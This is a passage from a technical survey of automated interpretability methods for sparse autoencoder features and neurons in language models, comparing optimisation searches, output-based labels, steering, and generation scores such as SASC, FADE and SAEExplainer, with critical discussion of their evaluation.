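Two features show what the searches can add to corpus examples. The top corpus examples for one suggest that it responds mainly to recent celebrities, but the EPO methods reached higher activations with famous people from the past. Neither the examples nor a label based on them would have led a writer model to try these people, particularly if it was instructed to stay close to the examples.

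The mistake is partly due to the small corpus. Neuronpedia searched only about 4.7 million tokens for a feature in this Gemma collection, and any particular historical figure may appear there only a few times, or never. Searching a larger corpus might well have corrected the mistake without any generated text.

It also isn't clear what the correct label would be. The feature might respond to fame in general and activate more strongly on names the model has seen more often. It might respond specifically to people who are no longer alive. Or the optimised passages might contain several names, which together raise the activation. A researcher could use counterfactuals to separate these possibilities, by completing one plain sentence, such as "The museum has a portrait of", with the names of recent and historical figures of similar fame, living and dead.

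Neuronpedia's description of the other feature was misleading, because the feature mostly activates on the number "1". GPT-4o wrote texts that fitted the description but activated the feature weakly, while the EPO methods found specific inputs that activated it strongly. GPT-4o was also given corpus examples, which presumably contained many 1s that a careful reader might have noticed, so it seems to have relied more on the wrong label than on the examples. This is a good reason to leave the label out when asking a model to work out what activates a feature, and the rewriting version of EPO does leave it out.

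Graham and colleagues chose these two features as illustrations. They suggest that such searches could help produce more precise labels automatically, but they didn't count how many of the 102 labels the searches would have changed.

### Why EPO did worse in the ADAPT comparison

In the tests by Cardoso and colleagues, EPO was one of the weakest methods. GCG reached a higher activation than EPO on 63.2% of features, and EPO matched the simple beam search. In ContextBench, however, EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. Both teams used features from Gemma 2 2B, so the difference must come mostly from how they ran and scored the methods.

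| | ContextBench | ADAPT comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that count | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 | All |
| EPO prompts kept at once | 8 | 6 |
| Rounds | 150 from each of three starts | 50 |
| Prompt length in tokens | 36 | 8 to 15 |
| GCG prompts per feature | 3 | 6 |
| EPO reached a higher activation than GCG | On 92.4% of features | On 36.8% |

The most obvious difference is that Cardoso's team compared raw activations, whatever the text looked like. Much of EPO's search goes toward fluent prompts with lower activations, which doesn't help when fluency isn't scored. In ContextBench, the range of 3 to 9 removed about 60% of GCG's prompts and left it with none on 22 features.

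But the range can't be the whole explanation, because EPO still averaged 3.33 and GCG 2.18 across all the ContextBench prompts, including those outside the range. The number of independent attempts probably matters too. Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG six prompts that developed separately and kept the best. EPO's six places all draw on the same pool of variants, so they soon fill with versions of one prompt, which makes an EPO search more like a single GCG search with extra work on fluency. In ContextBench, EPO had the advantage, because it developed a group of eight prompts from each of three starts while GCG developed only one from each. EPO also ran for three times as many rounds as in Cardoso's comparison.

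The strength of the penalty also differed. Graham's team divided each feature's activation by a corpus maximum both during and after the search, so a given $\lambda$ should have about the same effect on every feature except those with a faulty divisor. Cardoso's team applied penalties from 0.1 to 15 and reported no such adjustment.

Neither comparison shows which method is best, because Cardoso and colleagues didn't test EPO with rewriting or infilling, and ContextBench doesn't include ADAPT. A fair comparison would give each method the same computing time and report activations with and without a fluency limit. It would also include ratings of how clearly the text shows the pattern, since Cardoso's raters saw no benefit from adding a fluency penalty to GCG.

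### A higher activation than any corpus example

Beating the corpus is easier for features that rarely activate. In 4.7 million tokens, a feature that activates on 0.001% of tokens is active only about 47 times, and a search that can try thousands of variants can easily exceed the strongest of those activations. A feature that activates on 1% of tokens is active about 47,000 times, so a prompt that beats all of those is more surprising. Graham and colleagues don't adjust for this difference.

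Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's prompts with a much larger corpus for a neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. The neuron responds to phrases that introduce an example, such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". They compared the prompts from 60 searches with the top 64 passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile, about 100 times as much text as Neuronpedia searched. At a cross-entropy of about 4, which is normal for the Pile, EPO's prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the corpus passages. So a search can find higher activations than a large corpus contains without producing gibberish, at least for this neuron. For random directions, fluent prompts fell slightly short of the corpus.

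The prompts show that the neuron also responds to misspellings such as "exmaple", which a corpus search would need a lot of text to find. It responds strongly to "ie example, if", which combines phrases that people rarely use together. Thompson and colleagues take such combinations as a sign that the neuron detects several phrases and adds up the evidence, behavior that ordinary text would hardly ever reveal.

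The prompts with the highest activations add little to what a fluent prompt already shows about the feature's main trigger. "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" reaches an activation of 7.34 with a cross-entropy of 3.48. "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" reaches 10.13 with a cross-entropy of 7.68. Both end in the same phrase, so the additional 2.8 units of activation must come from the strange words before it.

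The garbled prompt may still contain a clue. Of the 14 prompts that Thompson and colleagues list for this neuron, four, including the two strongest, contain "percent", "percentage" or a percent sign. The neuron may respond more to examples that involve quantities, or the search may have found the word more than once by chance. A quick first check would be to replace "percent" with "general" in an ordinary sentence that ends in "for example". Optimised prompts are a good source of ideas like this, which researchers can then test in plain text.

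Prompts that activate a neuron more strongly than any corpus example can still be hard to interpret. EPO also found such prompts for a neuron in layer 3 of the same model, where the highest corpus activation was 4.6. They contained words such as "nodal" and "subsystem", numbered list items and the word "depending", and the team could not work out what connected them. Optimised prompts, like top corpus examples, also leave out weaker triggers. Activations above 5 in the layer 10 neuron come almost exclusively from example phrases, but many unrelated prompts produce activations up to 5.

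### Newer writer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and writer models have improved a great deal since, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the ContextBench comparison with a newer one. A stronger model would probably be better at noticing the 1s in the corpus examples despite the misleading label. It would have less of an advantage with the celebrity feature, where the examples themselves are misleading and a model could discover the mistake only by making a guess and measuring the result.

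A stronger writer model doesn't necessarily improve the search. In the story task, Graham's team replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini for the rewriting step. Average cross-entropy fell from 8.46 to 5.38, because GPT-4o-mini focused on making the text fluent while GPT-4o kept closer to the search's odd wording. The average effect on the predicted word was also slightly smaller. But more of the text fell within the cross-entropy range of 3 to 9, and the GPT-4o-mini version won 60% of the comparisons in that range.

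The instructions given to the writer model may matter as much as the model itself. *SAEExplainer*, from June 2026, has a writer model produce varied test sentences from a label alone, each 15 to 30 words long and in natural, grammatical English. Those requirements suit a feature for celebrities, but they make it harder to activate a feature that responds to program code, German or broken formatting. A low activation for such a feature could reflect the instructions rather than a fault in the label.

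## Finding text for features that no corpus example activates

If no corpus example activates a feature, a search for activating text is harder to start, because every prompt may score zero. People often call a feature dead when they have found no activation in one corpus, but *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines a dead feature as one that never activates on any input. Training can leave a feature in this state permanently, because a feature that never activates gets no gradient and so never changes.

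The problem comes up in ordinary research. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses SAE features to choose training data. Of the four features it ranked highest in one set of experiments, three had no recorded activations on Neuronpedia. Two of these had labels that no one could check.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried to overcome the lack of activating examples by starting from a feature's effect on the model's output, which a researcher can measure without any activating text.

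### Labels from a feature's effect on the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues label an SAE feature in two ways, both based on its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$, which the SAE uses to rebuild the model's internal vector.

One is projection. It applies the model's last step, which scores every possible next token, to the feature's direction alone:

$$\mathbf{s} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d})$$

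Here LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the token scores. The feature should promote the tokens with the highest entries in $\mathbf{s}$ and suppress those with the lowest. GPT-4o mini labels the feature based on the top and bottom 50 tokens.

The other method, amplification, runs 32 random passages of 32 tokens through the model while holding the feature at a high activation, and records how much each token's score changes on average. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the tokens whose scores changed most. Unlike projection, amplification accounts for what later layers do with the feature's contribution, because it measures the effect on the model's output.

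The team estimate that either method, applied to all the MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B, takes less than 1% of the computation needed to record activations on a corpus the size of Neuronpedia's.

The team's web summary, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describes a feature that activates most on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", but promotes tokens including "week", "day" and "year". The feature seems to help the model write phrases such as "election year". Someone who looked only at its output would label it a feature for units of time.

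### Testing the labels on written sentences

To test a label against the feature's inputs, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. They took the maximum activation in each sentence, and the label passed if the average was higher for the first five than for the neutral five.

This test is lenient. A label can pass even if only one sentence out of five activates the feature, as long as the neutral sentences don't activate it. The prompt asked for neutral sentences unrelated to the label, so a label that is much too broad can also pass.

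To test the label against the feature's effect on output, the team amplified the feature while the model continued short openings such as "I think". They did the same with two random features, and a judge model picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The table gives the percentage of labels that passed each test, with the input test first. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its results.

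| Basis of the label | Gemma 2 2B, residual SAE features | Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAE features | Llama 3.1 8B, residual SAE features | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top corpus examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Amplification | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
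| All three combined | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |

Labels from corpus examples described the input better in all four columns. Labels from the output usually did better on the output test, but not for the Llama SAE features, where projection did worse than corpus examples and amplification tied with them.

The neurons' high input scores are less impressive than they look, because a neuron has some nonzero value on almost any sentence, so a random label should pass about half the time. A random label would rarely pass for an SAE feature, which is usually zero on all ten sentences, because a tie counts as a failure.

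Giving GPT-4o mini all three kinds of evidence raised the input score for Gemma's residual features by 10 points over corpus examples alone. The output tokens probably added useful information, since the corpus evidence was only five passages per feature. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest that longer descriptions give the writer model more chances to include an activating word.

### Activating features thought to be dead

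The results for Gemma's residual features suggest that labels from the output can lead to activating text almost as often as labels from corpus examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried labels from the output on features that had no corpus examples. In some Gemma 2 SAEs, up to 29% of features had no activation on Neuronpedia, which they say samples 25,000 passages of 128 tokens (3.2 million tokens in total).

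They took 1,850 of these features from Gemma 2 2B, spread equally across layers and between the residual stream and the MLPs. For each feature, they prepared about 1,600 prompts:

- Gemini wrote 150 sentences from the output-based labels.
- A program made about 1,450 strings from the tokens that projection and amplification had found. Some had a single token after the marker that opens every text, and others combined 2 to 32 tokens at random.

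The strings included suppressed tokens as well as promoted ones, because either might be related to what activates the feature. The team counted a feature as revived if any of the 1,600 prompts activated it at all.

The prompts revived 491 residual features, which the team report as 62%, and 85 MLP features, or 9.1%. If the sample were split equally between the two types, 491 would be about 53%, so the team must have sampled fewer residual features or left some out of the percentage. Of the 576 revived features, 423 responded to a single token after the opening marker. The team attribute only 70 to Gemini's sentences, and the other 83 presumably needed a longer string.

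So most of these residual features were not strictly dead, since a single activation is enough to prove that a feature can activate. The experiment gives much weaker evidence that the output-based labels were responsible, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues report no control with unrelated tokens. If a feature activates on one in 1,000 arbitrary strings of this kind, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of 1,600 such strings will activate it.

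A simple control would be to test each feature on the prompts the team prepared for a different dead feature. If those prompts activated nearly as many features, the labels would explain little of the success.

A token directly after the opening marker is also an unusual input, because it has no context and a corpus of long passages contains few such cases. Some features may have responded to the token's position or its rarity. Placing the same token in the middle of an ordinary sentence would help separate these possibilities.

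The main example is a feature in layer 23 that promotes tokens about games and players. Text that the model wrote with the feature amplified also mentioned games. The prompt that activated the feature fits this theme. It was a bold heading, "Player Agency", followed by "Choices and consequences, branching narratives". The real trigger is probably much narrower than games and players, because 3.2 million tokens of ordinary text must contain plenty about games, and none of it activated the feature. The trigger might involve the formatting or the language of game design.

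A researcher may not need a label to find single tokens that activate a feature. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can insert every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as the opening marker followed by the token, and record which ones activate the feature. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so trying each one after the marker means processing about half a million tokens, far fewer than in Neuronpedia's sample. The same pass can also record the activations of every feature in a dictionary.

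Liu and colleagues tested this on 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, using sentences that should activate each feature and related ones that shouldn't. Labels that began from single tokens initially scored 72.7%, compared with 82.1% for those that began from Neuronpedia's examples. After the agent revised the labels, the gap narrowed, with scores of 88.5% and 91.4%. Single tokens can therefore be a good starting point, although the study did not select dead features.

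### Writing under steering, then rereading the text

Steering can also use the feature's own direction $\mathbf{d}$. At each token, a program adds $\alpha\mathbf{d}$ to the model's internal vector $\mathbf{h}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model then continues the text.

As with Plug and Play steering, only the activation in the unaltered model counts as evidence about the text. If $\mathbf{w}$ is the encoder direction, which determines the feature's activation, and $b$ is its offset, steering changes the value before ReLU to

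$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{d}) + b = (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b) + \alpha\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d})$$

The last term does not depend on the text. Suppose that, in the unaltered model, a sentence about a late train gives $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b = -20$, so the feature's activation is zero. With $\alpha = 60$ and $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d} = 0.8$, the steered value is $-20 + 48 = 28$, and the feature appears to be strongly active on trains.

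Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) include this rereading step in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. For each of the 16,384 features in an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they generated 896 passages of 32 tokens with the steered model. They then ran the passages through the model without steering and compared every feature's average activation with its average on unsteered text.

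Steering with a wedding feature produced text that activated that feature. Its average activation rose by 2.35, the second-largest increase after a feature for wedding invitations and venues, which rose by 2.42. But steering with a feature that activates on the month in dates like "1st of January" made the model write the digits of years. The ten largest increases were all in other features, mostly for numbers. Steering with a feature for the word "say" increased the activation of a feature for "hello". In both cases, the model wrote what tends to follow the text that activates the feature instead of writing that text.

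Chalnev and colleagues chose the month example deliberately, so it doesn't show how often this happens. They used averages because they wanted to measure the overall effect of steering. To find activating text, a researcher would instead look at the highest activation in each passage, because one success among 896 passages is useful even if it barely changes the average.

A newer method trains a model to write text that passes the rereading step. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) insert a chosen direction at a placeholder token in the prompt of a copy of Qwen3.6-27B. The copy writes a passage, and the original model reads it without the inserted direction. Reinforcement learning rewards the copy when the original's internal vector at some token points in nearly the same direction as the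 inserted one.

Eight passages from this model activated the target SAE feature 89% of the time, and for 30% of features they exceeded the highest activation in the corpus. The method never activated 6.5% of the features. These figures are for features in general, and a set selected as dead would probably be harder to activate. The passages varied less than corpus examples, and a labelling model wrote worse labels from them. They may be more useful for finding a first activation than for working out everything a feature responds to.

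### Do features respond to the words they promote?

Using output to guess at activating text assumes that the two resemble each other. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested this on 100 random features per layer in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used projection to list each feature's 20 most promoted tokens, $\ell$, and collected the most strongly activating token from each of 20 to 100 corpus sentences, $T$. The input score is the share of activating tokens that appear in the promoted list:

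$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model likely to produce one of the listed tokens. After a neutral opening, "In my experience,", the program finds the highest-ranked token from $\ell$ and calculates

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is how much $P$ rises when the program amplifies the feature.

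Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Features in the middle layers usually scored low on both. Few features scored high on both, so Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly affect what the model writes.

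A feature in layer 8 with an input score of 0.82 activates on the word "primary", and projection also returns forms of "primary". But strongly amplifying the feature makes the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared. Projection therefore identifies the feature's trigger but not its output, while steering mostly produces the word that follows the trigger.

A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Projection returns forms of "hair", and steering produces sentences about hair. The feature may activate when "hair" is likely to come next, as in "She brushed her". If so, a prompt that contains only "hair" could fail to activate it, while a steered sentence could succeed because it includes the words that lead up to "hair".

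Steering with a feature doesn't necessarily produce text that activates it, even for the few features with high scores on both measures. For example, steering with a feature that activates on "contact" produced "lenses".

The input score considers only individual tokens, so a feature with a low score might still activate on a passage about the concept it promotes. Comparisons of labels allow for this, but they also find that input and output meanings often differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels from corpus examples with labels from projection for 100 Gemma features. They judged the two labels similar for 41% of the features. The output label was a more general version of the input label for 23%, the labels described complementary aspects for another 23%, and they had no clear relation for 13%. The team considered only labels that had passed both tests, so agreement may be lower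 for features in general. Liu and colleagues found that input and output meanings were not equivalent for 70.7% of the features with reliable labels for both.

### When output is a useful first guess

The model's design also matters. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also found that the encoder and decoder directions of its SAE features are closely aligned. Together, these facts make projection a good guess at the input in early layers. If $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the vector for token $t$ and $\mathbf{w} \approx c\,\mathbf{d}$ for some positive number $c$, then, ignoring the rescaling step,

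$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}_t \approx c\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{e}_t)$$

The right-hand side is proportional to the token's projection score, so the tokens that the feature appears to promote are also the ones whose input vectors activate it most. This matters less in later layers, after the model has added a lot of other information to each token's vector. It may also explain why single tokens revived so many residual features but few MLP features, since the residual stream carries the token's own vector forward and an MLP's output doesn't.

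Llama 3.1 8B uses separate matrices for input and output tokens. When Liu and Deng projected its SAE features onto input tokens, many early features matched a coherent group of tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the layers. For output tokens, the share started near zero and rose to over 50% in the last layer. To find what activates an early Llama feature, projecting its encoder direction onto input tokens should therefore work better than projecting its decoder direction onto output tokens, which is unlikely to help. Gur-Arieh and colleagues revived dead features only in Gemma 2, so their success rate may not hold for models like Llama.

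De Schamphelaere's team tested the difference between reading and writing directions on features whose triggers they knew. They added small components to a model, each of which reads one direction and writes another. One made the model produce "rage, hate, destroy" after the word "Norway". For triggers that were ordinary words like this, 69% of the passages generated from the reading direction named the trigger when only the better sign of the direction was counted for each component, and 35% did when both signs were counted. No passage named a trigger that was a three-digit code. Given the writing direction, the method often recovered the words that the component made the model produce. A researcher who relied on passages from the writing direction would have tested sentences about hatred and missed the trigger, "Norway".

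Promoted words can still help in such cases if the writer model treats them as possible next words instead of as the topic. For the feature that promotes "week" and "year", the writer model could be asked for passages that could plausibly continue with one of those words, and some of these passages might mention an election or an inauguration. Gur-Arieh made such passages less likely by instructing Gemini to write literal sentences that contained the words of the label.

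## SASC, which scores a label by the text written from it

Summarize and Score (SASC) uses sentences written from several possible labels to choose between them. It is slightly older than the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who used such sentences to check finished labels. In *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) tested SASC on artificial features whose correct labels they knew. Such tests are rare in research on generated text.

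### Five labels, with twenty sentences for each

SASC needs only a function that takes text and returns one number. For a neuron, that number can be the average activation over the text. The method has four steps.

1. The program runs every distinct three-word phrase from a corpus through the function and ranks the phrases by response.
2. It draws 30 phrases at random from the top 50 and asks GPT-3 what they have in common. GPT-3 proposes five labels.
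3. For each label, GPT-3 writes ten sentences that fit it and ten that don't.
4. The program measures the response to every sentence, gives each label a score and keeps the label with the highest.

If $x^+$ stands for the sentences that fit a label and $x^-$ for the unrelated ones, the label's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mean } f(x^+) - \text{mean } f(x^-)}{\sigma_f}$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the responses to the corpus. A score of 1 means that text written from the label raises the average response by one standard deviation.

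Suppose a feature responds to musical instruments. Its activation is roughly 9 for sentences about string instruments, 7 for wind instruments, 2 for singers or albums, and 1 for unrelated sentences, and $\sigma_f$ is 2. Three of the five labels might score as follows.

| Label | What the ten matching sentences mention | Mean, matching | Mean, unrelated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Five instruments (mean 8), five singers or albums | 5 | 1 | 2.0 |
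| Musical instruments | Five strings, five wind instruments | 8 | 1 | 3.5 |
| String instruments | Ten strings | 9 | 1 | 4.0 |

SASC rightly prefers "musical instruments" to "music", but it would return "string instruments", which is too narrow.

SASC uses the written sentences only to choose among five candidate labels, which come from the corpus phrases. If none of the five is right, SASC still returns the highest-scoring one. Singh and colleagues note, for example, that a corpus with no mathematics is unlikely to lead to a label about mathematics.

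### A test with known answers

The team built 54 artificial features from an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Each feature had a keyphrase, such as "sports" or "sarcasm", and responded more strongly to texts whose vectors were closer to the keyphrase's, so the keyphrase was the correct label.

The team measured what the written sentences contributed by comparing SASC with a version that summarised the top phrases but did not score the resulting labels. The table gives the percentage of features for which each method found the right label, averaged over three runs.

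| Condition | SASC | Summary of top phrases alone |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus suited to the feature | 88% | 75% |
| Corpus chosen at random from the other topics | 67% | 54% |
| Noise added to the responses | 68% | 46% |

Gradient ascent, the method of Poerner and colleagues, found the right label for only 9% of the features with the suitable corpus.

This is unusually strong evidence for adding generated text to corpus examples. Most other studies measure success by agreement with a label or a set of top examples, either of which might be misleading. Here the right answer was fixed in advance, and both versions of the method started from the same kind of corpus phrases, so the gain of 13 to 22 points comes from testing each label on text generated from it.

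The largest gain is the least convincing because the team added the noise only while ranking the corpus phrases, and SASC could still score its labels on clean responses. In practice, a noisy feature would make both the ranking and the scoring less reliable.

The rule for counting a label as right was also generous. A program looked for certain words in each label, and a person then corrected its mistakes. For the keyphrase "ungrammatical", the program accepted any label that contained "grammar" or "punctuation". This probably inflates both columns of the table, so the 88% is more doubtful than the difference between the methods. In a separate check, a program matched each SASC label to the most similar of the 54 answers and found the right one 81.5% of the time.

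More importantly, the artificial features may not resemble real ones. Each had a single topic and responded weakly to anything near it, so even a corpus on the wrong subject would contain some phrases that scored higher than others and pointed roughly toward the topic. An SAE feature would probably be zero on every phrase in such a corpus, leaving nothing to rank.

### Human labels for features in BERT

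Singh and colleagues also applied SASC to brain responses and to dictionary features in BERT. For 31 of the BERT features, they compared SASC's labels with labels people had written for an earlier study. SASC's label scored higher 61% of the time, and its labels averaged 1.6, compared with 1.0 for the human-written ones.

SASC had an advantage in this comparison because it chose its labels for a high score, whereas the human labellers did not. Its higher average also comes entirely from two features. Without them, the averages would be about 1.0 for SASC and 1.1 for the human labels.

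For one of the two, the human label was "Consecutive of noun (Enumerating)", which means lists of nouns, and scored −0.83. The SASC label, "different aspects of culture, such as art, music, literature, history, and technology", scored 9.83 and is itself a list of nouns. GPT-3 may well have written more lists in response, which would activate the feature whether or not they were about culture. It may have written about grammar when asked for phrases similar to the concept of enumerating nouns.

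For another feature, the human label "left. Verb. leaving, exiting" scored 4.44 and the SASC label "leaving or being left" scored 0.90, though the two labels mean almost the same thing. The human label probably scored higher because sentences written from it contained the word "left" more often. A generation score depends on both the label and the text a particular writer model produces from it, so a small change in wording can affect the score more than a change in meaning.

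### Narrow labels and easy controls

A label that is too narrow can still get a high generation score, as "dog" can for a neuron that responds to pets. If the feature responds most strongly to what the label covers, as the instrument feature does to strings, the narrow label even scores higher than the correct one.

Oikarinen and colleagues, who class SASC among the measures based on a difference in mean activation, tested such measures on neurons with known concepts. To imitate a label that is too narrow, they unmarked half of the inputs marked as containing the concept. The difference in means fell for only 60% of neurons, because the unmarked inputs joined a much larger group of controls and hardly changed its average. When they doubled the number of marked inputs to imitate a label that is too broad, the difference fell for 99%. As a remedy, they suggest pairing generated text with a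 corpus test of what else activates the neuron, as Huang's team did.

SASC's controls are easy, like the neutral sentences in Gur-Arieh's test. A writer model prompted for text unrelated to stopping will probably write about gardens or tax returns. Such text can't show whether a feature that responds to "don't stop" also responds to "bus stop".

Ten sentences of each kind is a small sample. If responses to them vary about as much as responses to the corpus do, the standard error of a score is $\sqrt{1/10 + 1/10} \approx 0.45$. The scores of five worthless labels would average zero, but the highest of the five would average about 0.5. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) shows the same effect on GPT-2 XL. Its method gives each neuron five labels and scores them by AUC. This is the chance that a text written from the label activates the neuron more than a control text does, so 0.5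 is no better than chance. With the labels shuffled between neurons, the average AUC was 0.52, but the best of each neuron's five labels averaged 0.65. Writing new sentences for the highest-scoring label and reporting only their score would remove this bias.

Dividing by $\sigma_f$ can also inflate the scores of SAE features that rarely activate. If a feature has an activation of $a$ on one in 10,000 corpus phrases and zero on the rest, $\sigma_f$ is about $0.01a$. If only one of the ten matching sentences then activates the feature, with activation $a$, the score is still $0.1a / 0.01a = 10$, which is higher than all but one of the scores in the BERT comparison.

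Reporting how often the text activates the feature avoids this problem but can discard useful information about how strongly the feature responds. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes 80 artificial features that responded strongly to one kind of scene, moderately to another and not at all to a third. Each correct label was compared with one that swapped the strong and moderate scenes. Scoring rules based only on whether the feature was active gave the correct label a higher score for at most 22 features, while a rule that used activation strength did so for all 80.

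### CoSy and the limits of the writer

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to image models. An image generator draws pictures from a neuron's label, and the program compares the neuron's activations on these pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs. For an output neuron, the correct label is the name of the class it stands for. These labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in each of four models, while random labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49.

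Those labels named objects, which an image generator can draw easily. For hidden neurons, the labelling method MILAN tended to produce abstract labels such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", and its average AUC was between 0.44 and 0.65. Kopf and colleagues think the scores were low partly because such labels are hard to draw. They also argue that a label too vague to draw may be too vague to help a person. That is fair for "similar patterns" but less so for "white areas", since a neuron could easily respond to white areas and a researcher would want to know if it did.

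### FADE, with a generation score beside corpus measures

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines a generation score, called clarity, with other measures of the same label. Clarity is $|2 \times \text{AUC} - 1|$, which is 0 when the activations of text written from the label and of control text overlap completely, and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Puri's team used corpus sentences as controls instead of generated ones because asking a model to leave out a concept can lead it to include that concept.

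For two other measures, GPT-4o mini rates whether passages from a corpus express the label. Responsiveness is high if passages that express the label activate the feature more than passages that don't. Purity is high if the strongest activations occur only on passages that express it. A fourth measure tests whether steering with the feature makes the model write about what the label describes.

The table shows average results for labels that the team wrote from top corpus examples. Each row covers 1,000 random features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B.

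| Features | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE with about 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE with about 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

SAE features scored higher than neurons on purity but lower on clarity. Puri and colleagues found a group of SAE features whose labels did fairly well on corpus passages but rarely led to activating text. For example, one feature activates on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". The corpus measures were high because the top corpus examples all fit that label. But a writer model given "belt" writes about trousers, which doesn't activate the feature, so the generated text showed that the label was too broad. The larger drop in clarity for the larger SAE suggests that such errors become more common as features become more specific.

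However, some of the low clarity may come from the instructions. The prompt called for varied and creative passages that did not have to state the concept explicitly. If a feature responds to one particular word, a passage that only alludes to that word will not activate it, even if the label is perfect.

### Training a labelling model on activations

*SAEExplainer* uses the activations to train the model that writes the labels, which is a copy of the subject model's chat version. A feature's direction is inserted into this copy's internal state, and it sees no corpus examples. It first learns to reproduce labels from Neuronpedia.

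The labelling model then proposes six labels for each of several thousand new features. A writer model produces four short texts from each label, and the label's score is the feature's highest activation on any of those texts. The training favours the highest-scoring label over one that scored at least 15% lower, if there is one. The improved model then proposes new labels, and the training repeats.

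The researchers tested the result on 300 unseen features per layer. Their main measure, from *SAGE* (2025), is the percentage of ten written sentences that reach more than half of the feature's highest corpus activation.

| Source of the labels | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default (GPT-4o mini) | 21.0% | 33.9% | 37.6% |
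| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 54.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 55.7% | 44.4% |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1% | 58.4% | 53.6% |

SAEExplainer also came first in a later layer of each model. But much of its advantage over Neuronpedia's default labels doesn't require special training. In the first two columns, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the labels closes at least three quarters of the gap.

### Whether the score is still a test

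Once a model has trained on a score, a high score is weaker evidence that its labels are right. As precautions, the researchers tested on new features and gave the writer model a different prompt from the one used in training. But both prompts asked for texts of 15 to 30 words that clearly matched the label, so a style of label that works well with one should work well with the other.

One such style is to list many specific words. Because the training score is the highest activation in any of four texts, adding words that might activate the feature can raise a label's score, and there is no penalty for words that don't. The label for the Dart feature names the language, two of its libraries, the "Zone" class, "async" and "Future". A sentence containing all of these reached an activation of 135.5, against a corpus maximum of 80.6, but it doesn't show which of them are needed to activate the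 feature.

Another label describes film titles that include the word "Hates". A text with three such titles, among them "The Dog Hates Mondays", reached an activation of 12.4, about four times the corpus maximum. A researcher could try "My dog hates Mondays" to test whether the feature needs a film title, and "The Dog Loves Mondays" to test whether it needs the word "Hates". The automatic tests include no sentences like these, because their low-activation sentences are supposed to be completely unrelated to the label.

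The training also appears to narrow the labels. When the researchers let the model propose ten labels per feature to select from instead of two, more of the written sentences activated the feature, but the labels became worse at describing what the feature makes the subject model write. The researchers conclude that optimising for maximum activation sacrifices broader meaning. Puri and colleagues saw something similar in neuron labels from a model that another group had fine-tuned on a simulation score. Those labels had slightly higher clarity than Puri and colleagues' own labels but much lower responsiveness and purity.

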